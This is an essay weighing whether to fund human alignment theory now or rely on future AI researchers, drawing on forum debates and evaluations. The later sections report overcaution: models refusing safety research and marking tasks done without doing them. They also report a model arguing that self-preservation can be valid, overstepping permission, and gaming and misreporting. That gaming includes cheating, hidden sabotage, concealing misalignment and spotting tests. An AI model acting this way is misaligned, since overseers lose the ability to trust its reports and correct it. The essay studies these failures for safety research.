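Greenblatt agreed that such systems would be a serious threat and at least difficult to control while using them productively, but he asked why Rogero assumed that their goals would be misaligned. Rogero answered that anyone who could build a powerful system without misaligned goals would not need it to solve alignment. Greenblatt thought this treated two different problems as one. People may be unable to align an AI far above human ability but still able to align one that is only just good enough to take over the research. The weaker system would have to pursue its developers'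 aims reliably while doing safety research, including on tasks they cannot easily check, but it would not have to share every human value.

Rogero suspected that the understanding needed to align even a weak AI would mostly carry over to superintelligence, so starting with the weaker system saves little. The two sides really disagree on this point, and neither has evidence from systems at the relevant level. But Rogero's first answer is circular because he treats aligning the helper and aligning its successor as the same task.

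Another commenter, Buck, had never assumed that the AI would be unaware of its misalignment, and he thought people could get useful work out of it anyway. If he is right, a misaligned AI might contribute something to the research, though Rogero's argument would still be a good reason to supervise it.

How long AI stays near human level also matters. One critic of *The Problem* argued that three years of AI systems roughly as good as people would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. A defender replied that people would still have to succeed on their first try with a system strong enough to kill them, because they can learn only from the failures of weaker ones. The critic granted that some risk was unavoidable, but saw no reason to think that methods that worked on the weaker systems would probably fail on the stronger ones. A few more years would therefore help, but nobody could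 be sure they had been enough before building the stronger systems.

Simon Lermen, also replying to Rogero, compared alignment to an excavation. Enough ordinary work can clear the ground if it is all sand, but if there is bedrock underneath, progress needs breakthroughs of genius and no amount of human-level AI labour will help. Lermen thought bedrock more likely, in which case the AI would have to be more capable, and probably more dangerous, before it could produce the missing theory. But he also thought the breakthroughs might be far beyond human ability, which would weaken the case for relying on people to make them.

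### Whether people could finish in time

If Wentworth and Rogero are both right, it is a mistake to wait for AI to produce theory, however cheap that theory becomes. Funding people to do theory as a hedge against AI research failing helps only if they can produce it without AI researchers, turn it into a working method and get developers to use it before much more powerful systems arrive. People who support this work only as a hedge have said much less about how it would succeed than about why AI will fail.

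MIRI's history is evidence against this case. In 2024 it announced that alignment research, including its own, had gone too slowly. It now calls this research "extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe" and treats it as a fairly small part of its activities. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI ties the value of technical work to whether policy can give researchers more time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on its governance team propose halting dangerous advances in AI until development can go on safely. MIRI strongly doubts present AI methods, but it also does not expect human theorists to solve alignment in time if AI keeps advancing at its current pace.

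The time available may be short. Besides OpenAI's own 2028 target, Lermen (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen warns that such statements come from commercial laboratories. If they are roughly right, a theorist who starts now has little more than two years before AI development could speed up dramatically. That leaves little time for the years of attempted counterexamples that Christiano had in mind, or for the practical work after them.

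The value of funding this theory as a hedge is roughly the chance that AI research fails, times the amount by which funding raises the chance that people then finish a usable theory in time, times the chance that developers adopt it. Suppose AI research has a 50% chance of failing, a large programme raises the chance of finishing from 1% to 3%, and developers adopt the result one time in three. The programme then helps in about one case in 300, which could still be worth a lot of money if the alternative is catastrophe. Proof that AI research was bound to fail would only double this figure, but the figure would be zero if people had no chance of finishing even with the funding.

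Getting developers to adopt theory made by people is a separate problem. They have a reason to look for something else if AI research fails visibly, but if it fails in the way Wentworth fears, they will believe they already have a solution, and a human theorist will be offering them a slower or more expensive one. James Payor, another commenter on Wentworth's post, complained that people with no good ideas for solving alignment were already using the prospect of AI solving it to justify faster development. A hedge against unseen failure therefore has to include a way to show developers that the AI's answer is wrong.

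How much time human theorists have also depends on how AI research fails. If AI systems are poor researchers in general, dangerous systems will probably arrive later too, and theorists may have the years they need. If AI systems are excellent at making AI more capable but bad or dishonest at alignment, theorists will have very little time. Supporters of a hedge worry most about this second case, in which a purely human effort is least likely to finish.

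Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of UK AISI's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a startup working on alignment theory, to found the nonprofit Sequent because "alignment is not on track". Sequent plans a portfolio of neglected research bets, aimed at methods that would give people more confidence in the safety of superintelligence. Funding several lines of theory makes sense when nobody knows which might work, but it doesn't speed up any of them. A funder who wants purely a hedge against AI research failing should ask each applicant what they could finish in two years without AI researchers, and why a developer would use it. If the only credible answer depends on a long pause in AI development, the funder also has to compare the grant with spending the same money on making that pause more likely.

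## The case for theory now as preparation for AI researchers

Some people expect AI systems to do most alignment research and still want to pay human theorists today. They think theory done now and AI labour later each make the other more valuable. On this view, cheap AI research is a reason to do some theory first, because people who understand the problem will get more out of the AI systems.

### Christiano's reply to Leike

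Leike linked to his proposal for an alignment MVP on the forum LessWrong, in a post titled *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Paul Christiano, who apparently wrote one of the replies, agreed with most of Leike's case. He called AI help with alignment a significant part of his optimism and a major reason his own work might not matter in the long term. But he saw many ways that delegating the research to AI could fail, and gave four reasons to do alignment research in advance.

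One reason was that AI systems may be worse at alignment than at causing trouble. In the extreme case, they become catastrophically dangerous before they can solve alignment, which is the hedge argument again. Christiano thought a milder case was more realistic, where AI does most of the alignment research but remains worse than people at some parts of it.

In the milder version, human skill becomes more valuable. Suppose a theorist spends a tenth of her time judging which assumptions are reasonable, and AI systems will soon do everything else almost instantly. Learning to make these judgements twice as fast would increase her output by about 5% today. Once AI does the rest, the same improvement would double her output, because judging is then the only part that takes her time. This argument fails if AI takes over the last tenth too, or if she could pick up the skill quickly when she needed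 it.

Christiano's second reason was that people may find it hard to tell what counts as progress in alignment. Those who are good at alignment research are more likely to know what to look for, so they are better placed to train an AI to do it. He thought this was the best argument for people working on alignment themselves, because if alignment is the most important task to automate, doing a lot of it is a great way to learn how to automate it.

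Another participant in the LessWrong discussion compared alignment to cryptography. He guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had already put into learning to recognise a good cipher, for example by discovering the attacks it has to withstand. If alignment is similar, most of the work comes before anyone can judge a proposal. But the comparison doesn't show who should do that work, since AI systems could also search for attacks.

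A third participant argued that people can check work in mathematics and physics because those fields have robust definitions of their main concepts, which alignment lacks. He saw research on the foundations of agency as the search for such definitions. If he is right, theory done now could make it possible for people to check much of the later AI research. His opponent replied that people can recognise a good definition much more easily than they can invent one. In that case, AI systems could propose definitions and people could choose among them, which would again favour waiting.

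Finished theory could also help people test AI researchers. Some of the tests Carlsmith proposes need excellent research that the model has never seen, and alignment has little such research. Theorists could supply some by completing results and keeping them out of training data.

Christiano's third reason was that some research has to happen in order. A hundred theorists cannot work out the consequences of a lemma that nobody has found yet, and a field cannot absorb a huge sum of money overnight. Early work may therefore allow much larger investments later. How much this matters depends on how AI systems outdo people. If their main advantage is that there are many of them, sequential research will stay slow, and a two-year head start is worth a lot. But if each system also works fifty times faster than a person, it could repeat those two years of work in about two weeks.

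His last reason was that alignment may have no solution. If people recognise this early and understand why, they can respond better, for instance by avoiding dangerous forms of AI. Worst-case theory helps with this because researchers explain how each method they reject fails. But a negative result would need to be far more convincing than an informal argument for developers to believe it, since they have carried on despite MIRI's long-standing argument that present methods will end in catastrophe.

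Christiano rated getting good alignment research out of early AI systems "comparably important" to doing alignment directly. He added that even under his best argument for direct work, researchers would still spend quite a significant fraction of their time on automation. His rating is a personal judgement from 2022, when AI systems could do very little research. It also compares the two tasks as a whole, so a funder would still need to know which is more underfunded now.

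### Nesov's argument for unfinished theory

Christiano's reasons are mostly about what people learn by doing research. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, is more interested in what they leave behind for AI systems to use. In April 2025, Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that theory can be worth starting even when people have no hope of finishing it in time:

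- When AI researchers arrive, someone has to choose what they work on.
- People can only hand over research directions that they have described clearly enough.
- Any work on a direction makes it easier to hand over, and even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can go into a prompt.
- Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue.

Nesov applies this mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. People might need decades to make either one practical. By contrast, he thinks work on the internals of language models could plausibly be useful soon, as could AI control, which tries to get safe, useful work from systems that may be misaligned. His argument applies even if powerful AI arrives soon, because a few years or even a few months of partial progress would still give the first AI researchers better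 instructions.

OpenAI's original plan is an example of what he wants to avoid. In Filan's AXRP interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the company would ask its automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence. This request is so broad that it leaves nearly every decision to the system. Someone who knows the theory of debate could ask a much narrower question, such as which rules would let an honest debater answer a very complex dishonest argument without exponentially more work. They could ask this without knowing the answer, but only because someone had already discovered the obstacle.

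An agenda only narrows the AI's choice of question, however. The AI still decides how to answer it, and may do so badly or dishonestly. Kabir Kumar, commenting on Nesov's post, accused him of assuming that an AI powerful enough for this research would have little agency. Another commenter, TAG, replied that current systems had little. That defence was weak, and is weaker now that OpenAI gives its systems research tasks that would take a skilled person days. But Nesov's argument doesn't require passive systems, because a system can work alone for days and still stick to the question it was given. His argument does fail for a scheming system, which might only pretend to follow the agenda.

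One commenter on the post compared alignment theory with research on ageing, where scientists should collect data now because AI will need records that span decades. The comparison suggests that theory is less urgent than it looks, because an AI could in principle redo all of a theorist's work but could not collect blood samples from 2026. A theorist can still help by saving the AI some time and giving it a human view of which questions matter, though neither contribution is irreplaceable in the way that old data are.

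Another commenter, Mis-Understandings, argued that if AI help is close, the most important things to have ready are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work. This favours research programmes in which people can tackle the hardest part first. A theorist who spends two years on the easy parts leaves the AI with notes on them but no evidence of whether the approach is a dead end.

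### Whether a rough agenda is worth its cost

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who also works on AI safety, accepted in a comment on Nesov's post that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better for a future AI researcher than nothing, but he asked how much better and what other work it would displace. He guessed that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful in practice. If powerful AI is only months or a few years away, deep theory takes time away from experiments on existing systems, or from policy and coordination.

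David Manheim, who strongly agreed with Nesov, complained that people plan as though their most likely forecast were certain. He pointed out that superintelligence could be a long way off even if an early form of general AI arrives soon. Suppose a funder considers short and long timelines equally likely and, for the short ones, accepts Segerie's factor of ten, which is only a guess. Theory then keeps 55% of the value it would have if timelines were certain to be long. A loss of 45%, rather than 90%, would still be enough to change the decision of a funder who only slightly preferred theory to experiments.

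Segerie also worried that a flawed agenda could do harm by entrenching bad ideas. When a human field follows a bad idea, some researchers waste their careers, but thousands of copies of an AI researcher could pursue it at once, during the short period when their work matters most. He would rather give AI researchers less but better guidance, perhaps about methodology or verification.

Nesov's argument partly answers Segerie's worry, because an AI without an agenda has to rely on its own judgement, which may also be wrong. A good AI researcher should also notice when its instructions make no sense. One that has learned to please its supervisors might follow them anyway, so the worry is most serious for the systems that people have least reason to trust. A funder can reduce the risk by supporting rival agendas and by paying theorists to write up objections and failed attempts. Worst-case theorists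 are well suited to this because they routinely produce failure stories.

Segerie's last objection was that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov, because they want their work to remain relevant and the argument lets them carry on as before. Another commenter, Haiku, called the argument "cope" and thought that AI governance was much more tractable. A convenient argument can still be correct, and Christiano made a case similar to Nesov's while admitting that AI might make his own work irrelevant. But a funder would be wise to get an opinion on each agenda from somebody who doesn't hope to be paid to work on it.

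### Who will direct the AI researchers

Even a good agenda is useless if nobody gives it to an AI system. In the most popular comment on Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic argued that the leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI researchers do or leave the decision to the AI systems. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, their systems are unlikely to pursue it, and the earlier human work will probably have been wasted. Theorists should therefore put much of their effort into credibility and into a widely accepted account of how their work would help. Jurkovic saw some hope that AI systems would recognise a neglected idea on their own and persuade the company to devote computing power to it.

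Wentworth, who doubts that people can outsource alignment at all, thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. He argued that no developer had a large lead and none kept its best models private for long. As long as one leading company kept selling access, outside researchers could use models nearly as good as the best for whatever they liked. They wouldn't need a chief executive's approval, but they would need the skill to use AI researchers well, which Wentworth thought they should be building.

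Lucas Teixeira replied that developers have far more computing power than anyone else. He expected that once AI systems can do AI research, developers would devote much more of that power to their own projects, and outsiders could no longer compete. Wentworth answered that several companies have plenty of computing power and only one has to sell. He also thought that building models and using them are different skills, which gives most developers a reason to keep selling. And he doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research.

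Thane Ruthenis could imagine all the leading developers withdrawing public access at about the same stage. A model might become so useful for hacking that the lawsuits and political pressure cost more than the sales bring in. Or it might become so good at running a business that its developer would earn more by starting companies than by letting customers do so. Another commenter doubted the second scenario, arguing that technology executives know too little about other industries. Ruthenis also described a less extreme outcome, where developers sell only to large, vetted customers who can pay very high prices.

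Delays in outsiders' access to new models would matter more if progress accelerated. Ruthenis pointed out that outsiders who are ninety days behind today have almost the same model as the developer, but during rapid acceleration, ninety days could separate models as different as GPT-2 and GPT-4. He suggested that a company friendly to alignment research should arrange early access with a developer such as Anthropic and share that access with a range of trusted researchers.

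In 2026 some developers restricted the release of their strongest models, so a funder can no longer assume, as Wentworth does, that the public will get prompt access. Theorists lose little if they have to wait a few weeks or if a model refuses to help with hacking, but they would lose far more if developers kept their best research systems for their own staff. Wentworth could still be right as long as one leading company sells a model that is good at theory.

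Teixeira's prediction about computing power is harder to assess. OpenAI's researchers now use a great deal of AI labour, but that doesn't show that outsiders are getting less. A shortage of computing power should hurt theory less than most research, because a theorist doesn't need to train a large model to prove a theorem. Running thousands of AI theorists would still be expensive, and they would compete with other uses for the same computers.

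Teixeira also argued that outsiders gain nothing by finishing their research sooner if somebody else finishes a catastrophic AI first, and Wentworth did not really answer this. Wentworth may be right that outsiders can do the research without a developer's permission, but the developer still has to use the result. So Jurkovic's advice about credibility applies to anyone who wants their theory to change how companies train their models, whether or not those companies run the AI researchers.

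### How preparation differs from a hedge

A funder who wants to prepare for AI researchers can support work that would be a poor hedge against their failure, and agent foundations is the clearest example. If people need decades to turn it into a training method, it would do little to protect against AI failing at alignment research in 2028. It could still be worth funding as preparation if two years of work would give AI researchers a sharper question and a record of what has already failed. The value of such work depends on how well people write the question and the test for an answer.

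The two aims also call for different amounts of engineering. In his comment on Nesov's post, Jurkovic recommends postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes it much easier. Work meant as a hedge can't wait, because people would have to finish the method without that help. Jurkovic admits that postponing has a drawback, since working software may be what convinces a developer to take a theory seriously. A small demonstration might be a sensible compromise.

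Preparation also means training people to supervise AI researchers. Jurkovic expects a period when AI systems are very good at carrying out research but bad at managing it, and leading developers are eager to hire experts to oversee large numbers of them. Developers are less likely to hire someone without recognisable credentials or good relations with the company. A funder might therefore do more good by helping a theorist gain experience with AI researchers, and a reputation among the people who run them, than by funding another theorem. If the funding is meant as a hedge, it matters more that theorists can keep working without a developer's help.

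Theorists who want AI systems to take up their agenda should publish it widely, so that models learn from it and developers come across it, but they should hold back some results and tests, because a model that has seen the answers can't be tested on them. Mis-Understandings noted that research on hiding things from AI is useful to people but makes little sense to hand over to an AI. A funder worried about scheming, by contrast, may want to pay for that research and keep the findings out of any text developers use to train their models.

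## Whether hard worlds are also worlds where AI researchers cannot be trusted

Worst-case theory matters most in hard worlds, where present methods fail on far more capable systems. A funder who expects AI to produce that theory needs to know how well AI researchers would do in those worlds. They could do much worse there than in easier worlds, because whatever makes alignment hard may also make it hard to build an honest AI researcher or to tell its good work from its bad work.

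### Why average reliability misleads

Suppose a hard world has a probability of 0.3, and automated alignment research succeeds 70% of the time on average. Success here means a correct solution that people have good reason to trust. Let r_hard be the chance of success in a hard world and r_easy the chance in an easy one. The average ties the two together:

0.3 × r_hard + 0.7 × r_easy = 0.7

If AI researchers do equally well in hard and easy worlds, r_hard and r_easy are both 0.7, and the chance that the world is hard and AI research fails is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. If r_easy is instead 0.9, easy worlds contribute 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, to the overall average of 0.7. That leaves 0.07 for hard worlds, so r_hard is 0.07 / 0.3, or about 0.23. The chance that the world is hard and AI research fails is then 0.3 × 0.77, which is also about 0.23 and more than two and a half times as high as before.

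| r_easy | r_hard | Chance of a hard world where AI research fails | Chance of an easy world where AI research fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

AI research fails 30% of the time in every row. Failures in easy worlds do less harm, because people could still get by with current methods and trial and error. In the bottom row, AI research fails in every world where people need new theory and works in all the others.

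The same correction applies to the rule that a funder should wait if *p* × *k* × *d* is greater than 1. Most of theory's value comes from hard worlds, so *p*, the chance that AI researchers do reliable work in time, should be close to r_hard. Suppose theory becomes five times cheaper (*k* = 5) and a later result is worth half as much (*d* = 0.5). If *p* is 0.7, the product is 1.75 and the funder should wait. If *p* is 0.23, the product is about 0.6 and the funder should pay theorists now. If theory becomes a hundred times cheaper, the funder should wait in either case, so the correlation matters most when AI makes theory only moderately cheaper.

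These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An expert who gives automated alignment research a 70% chance of working could have any row of the table in mind. A funder should therefore also ask how likely it is to work if alignment is hard.

### What could make a world hard

The discussion around *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* suggests why AI researchers might be harder to trust in hard worlds. The reasoning can be pictured as a graph of how hard an AI system is to align against how capable it is. In an easy world, the line is nearly flat because more capable systems naturally follow instructions and learn complex human values. In a hard world, it climbs steeply because more capable systems are much more likely to deceive people and protect themselves. An automated alignment researcher must be capable enough to do the research and aligned enough to do it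 honestly, and in a hard world the first requirement makes the second much harder to meet. One participant in the discussion concludes that alignment research can keep up in such a world only if people limit progress in AI capabilities.

But a steep line doesn't show what makes alignment difficult, and some kinds of difficulty are much worse for AI researchers than others.

Alignment might be hard only because it takes an enormous amount of ordinary research. That would not make an AI researcher dishonest or its results hard to check, and cheap AI labour would help greatly. The main danger is running out of time. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes one feedback loop in which AI improves safety and another in which it improves capabilities. The safety loop has to outpace or restrain the capability loop at every stage. A comment on Carlsmith's article adds that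 capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, because its developers can always recover from a failure and try again. In that case, a large amount of work could still lower r_hard, but a slowdown would help more than a better theory.

Alignment might instead be hard because people cannot tell real progress from apparent progress. Developers, much like Wentworth's ignorant client, would then use the same poor judgement to train the AI researcher and to decide which of its results to keep. Human theorists would suffer from poor judgement too, but they have not been through a training process that rewards whatever persuades a judge.

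Training might also tend to produce schemers. The forum post *wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* gives an extreme version of this worry, about an AI that could do 100,000 hours of useful alignment research in a couple of months. The post argues that such a system would be powerful and goal-oriented, and that it could not be aligned enough to do the research unless people had already worked out how to align systems of that kind. If this is right, r_hard is close to zero. But the argument assumes that nobody can get so much research from a less dangerous kind of system, such as many copies of a model that works on one narrow question at a time. Carlsmith in effect hopes this assumption is false, since he hopes the first automated researchers will resemble present models, which he thinks are probably not scheming.

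Finally, present methods might work up to about the level of the best human researchers and fail only beyond it. This kind of hard world best suits the plan, because the AI researcher could be trustworthy even though people don't yet know how to align its more capable successors, and it could work on that problem. Greenblatt and Rogero disagree about whether there is such a gap between AI that can do this research and AI that present methods can't align.

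Even there, trust would not be simple. Greenblatt thinks that aligning wildly superhuman AI, even while accepting a 30% risk of takeover, would require a great deal of new research that people cannot judge effectively. He hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems that are aligned and wise enough make sure the next generation is too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out how demanding each hand-over would be. Someone has to estimate the chance that the next AI researcher is not scheming. If that researcher will also do alignment research, they must also estimate whether its output will be good enough to assess its successor. If each of ten hand-overs independently had a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten would go well is only about 60%.

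A real hard world would probably combine several of these difficulties. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands the scale of difficulty that Hubinger borrowed from Olah. A later article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, predicts that verification will become harder towards the top of the scale, where systems deceive their developers. If so, people also tend to judge research badly in worlds where training produces schemers, which would lower r_hard further.

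However, if AI systems keep getting caught misbehaving, developers may take more care, spend more on safety and slow down. If everyone can see the difficulty, r_hard could therefore remain fairly high. The presence or absence of signs of trouble in present models is useful evidence for this reason too.

### Testing whether models sabotage safety research

The most direct tests come from UK AISI, which gave models the chance to undermine safety research and watched what they did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

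Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model played the user and simulated the results of the assistant's actions. The assistant's job was to monitor or change an AI model's behaviour, for example by producing training data that would make the model less inclined to protect itself. Each task gave the assistant several ways to do a poor job on purpose. The team varied the aim and method of the research, whether the assistant worked on itself or a different model, and whether it helped a user or worked alone.

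The team found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people who read a sample of the flagged runs judged every one a false alarm. In most of these, the assistant had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification.

However, the two newer Claude models often refused to help. They objected mainly to the aim of the research, and it made little difference overall whether the assistant was working on itself. Sometimes they argued that a model's wish to preserve itself could be valid, or that people should approve any change to a model's training. When working alone, they sometimes marked a task as complete without attempting it. GPT-5 did not refuse in this way, and Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

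The researchers ran into the same problem in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception. In another project, it helped only after a researcher wrote a document explaining why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 refused even then.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage, since people can see it and use another model. But models that decline research they disapprove of would have some influence over which alignment research gets done. That would be a serious problem if every model capable of doing the work had the same objections.

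UK AISI's next study suggests that developers can fix this. Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four later Claude models in 297 scenarios (*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). They again found no spontaneous sabotage, and refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of Opus 4.7. All four models sometimes left part of a task undone.

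The team also tested what a model does when sabotage is already under way. They had another model generate realistic records of an AI assistant undermining a project, cut each record off partway and let the model under test continue from there. This could matter because one AI system may take over a project from another. Sonnet 4.6 actively continued the sabotage in 4% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3%, Mythos Preview in 7% and Opus 4.7 in none. UK AISI also looked at cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65% of these cases, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting the work to the user as harmless, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview does this.

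These results are reassuring about what models do by default in such tests, but they have two weaknesses. The first is that sabotage could be rare and still matter. Suppose the 297 scenarios were a fair sample of real research tasks, and a model went through each once without sabotage. The 95% confidence limit on its true sabotage rate would still be about 1%, or a hundred tasks in every ten thousand.

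The other is that models can often tell when they are in a test. Souly and colleagues tried to prevent this by copying the tools and prompts of Claude Code, a real coding assistant. This worked for ordinary tasks, where even the best model could pick out the test only 62% of the time. But models still recognised the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was unusually sensitive. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it could reason first. For Opus 4.5 the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the team could not read its reasoning.

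If real safety research looks just as sensitive, a model might suspect a test there too and behave equally well, which would make the results more informative. But a more capable model might learn to distinguish real research from tests. In the later study, Opus 4.7 had the best record on sabotage but also mentioned the possibility of a test unusually often, so its clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise warns governments against relying on such tests alone. Research on deliberate underperformance is similarly inconclusive. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reports that training can make covert behaviour much rarer without eliminating it.

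### Misbehaviour in ordinary work

Models behave worse when they simply have a hard task. Greenblatt's account for Redwood Research is based mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large tasks that ran unsupervised for a long time. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very difficult task that no program could grade cleanly.

In one case, several copies of a model had tried to improve a score, and Greenblatt asked another copy to merge their approaches. One approach was blatantly cheating. The merging copy acknowledged this as soon as he asked, but it had not mentioned it before, and he had already wasted time refining the combined result.

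Using a second model as a reviewer helped, but reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. He solved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of another with prompts and checks he designed himself, which required his own judgement.

Greenblatt thinks these models behave this way because developers trained them on tasks that are hard to grade, which rewarded work that looked successful. He does not think they are scheming. If he is right, the problem will be most severe on tasks where people have the most trouble checking the work. That would make AI researchers less reliable in a world where alignment is hard to judge, even if no system ever has a hidden goal.

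His April 2026 forecast supports the same point. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But he thought a similar problem was very likely to persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. Developers could therefore make AI researchers more reliable on average without making them any better at the theory that a hard world needs, which in the table would raise r_easy but leave r_hard unchanged.

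This is one researcher's experience, and he says his unusual ways of using models probably elicit their worst behavior. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding tool oversells its work less. His account is still more relevant here than a survey of ordinary users, because alignment theory, like his work, is difficult, open-ended and hard to check.

One reply to Greenblatt is that innocent incompetence may be more dangerous than misaligned behaviour. People notice overselling because it also happens on easy tasks. If developers fixed it, their models might try hard to solve alignment, get the hardest parts wrong, and convince both themselves and their users that the work was right. Greenblatt allows for this, since he says the poor work he expects could come mostly from a lack of ability and that the systems may not know it is poor. For a funder, the cause makes little difference to r_hard,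 but it affects how easily anyone would notice the failure.

METR (2026) found that cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer.

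METR estimated the time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded attempts that involved cheating, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. It did not consider any of the three estimates reliable. A funder trying to predict when AI systems will be ready to do theory has the same problem, because a long time horizon may partly measure how well a model cheats.

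OpenAI's tests of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, suggest that such problems do not always shrink as models improve. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company dropped a launch planned for October after internal tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but also more willing to go on without permission and to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

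That combination is awkward for anyone who wants to use AI as a researcher. Greenblatt complains that models give up early and hide it, but a model that never gives up may do things nobody authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off. Still, the company found the problem before release, which is better than discovering it later in the model's alignment research.

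### What this shows about more capable systems

The evidence is least informative about hard worlds where alignment methods fail only once AI exceeds human level, because tests of present models cannot show what happens beyond that level.

It is also weak evidence about scheming, since a capable schemer would try to pass the tests. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and that honest models always pass. If nine schemers in ten would pass, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%. If two in ten would pass, it falls to about 2%. The tests were probably closer to the second case for older models, which were less able to plan and hide their reasoning. The tests will move towards the first case as models improve. OpenAI expects the potential for harmful scheming to grow as AI systems take on more complex tasks and longer-term goals.

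The evidence is strongest on poor judgement. Greenblatt's explanation depends on how developers grade hard tasks, and a more capable model does not make those tasks easier for people to grade. It may do the work better, but it will also get better at making bad work look good. This problem will remain unless developers find better ways to grade or honesty learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

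METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse misbehavior. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. In some of OpenAI's own incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

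METR argues that what good behaviour shows depends on how developers achieved it. If they fixed the cause of misbehaviour, seeing less of it is good news. If they trained the model against the signals their monitors use, the same result might only show that the monitors no longer work. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, but said that outsiders would need deep access to internal systems to know whether a developer had fixed the cause or trained against the signals. That access matters a good deal to a funder who wants to base decisions on a developer's safety record.

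Greenblatt describes the same ambiguity with two scenarios. In "Easyland", AI systems are not scheming. In "Lurkville", they are scheming and biding their time, and nobody has caught them. People cannot tell the two apart unless they can be confident that the systems are too weak to hide scheming. He thinks the most likely scenario when AI research is first fully automated is "Slopolis", where very capable systems produce sloppy work that looks good. But he would worry much more about hidden scheming if developers adopted designs in which models reason or store memories in a form that people cannot read. He thinks developers will probably adopt such designs before AI research is fully automated.

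### Whether warning signs would come in time

A funder might reasonably watch for signs of a hard world and pay for theory only when they appear. *How difficult is AI alignment* supports part of this idea, since it describes what people should expect to observe at different levels of difficulty. A funder could choose some of those observations in advance as triggers for new grants.

Some signs have already appeared, and developers have responded. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and then restored limited access. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admits errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. The company did not think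 these errors made the model significantly dangerous, but said that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

These cases show that developers notice trouble and sometimes act on it even when doing so hurts them. They tend to respond with better tests, closer monitoring and more training. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI planned to find the cause and reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. That response is sensible in an easy world, but in a hard one it might remove the visible problem without removing its cause. Developers would then lose a sign that could have prompted someone to look for a better theory.

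Timing is the other difficulty. Christiano expected that a good method would need to withstand some years of attempts to break it. If the first unmistakable case of scheming came to light in June 2027, OpenAI's target date for a more capable AI researcher would be only nine months away. Theorists could use AI systems to help, but the discovery would be a strong reason not to trust those systems with theory.

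A clear enough sign might also create more time. OpenAI has already written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If a serious incident led to a long slowdown, theorists could start then and still finish something useful, but they would need a group of people who already understood the problem.

None of this helps if a hard world looks easy until it is too late. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent, so that they hand over research and have little margin for error when the successes stop. This could happen without scheming if AI researchers did well on the first problems people gave them but failed unnoticed on the ones that mattered, and then no trigger based on bad behaviour would go off. A funder who worries about this case has to fund some theory before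 any warning, and should treat good results from AI researchers as a poor reason to cancel it unless those results include problems that are hard to check.

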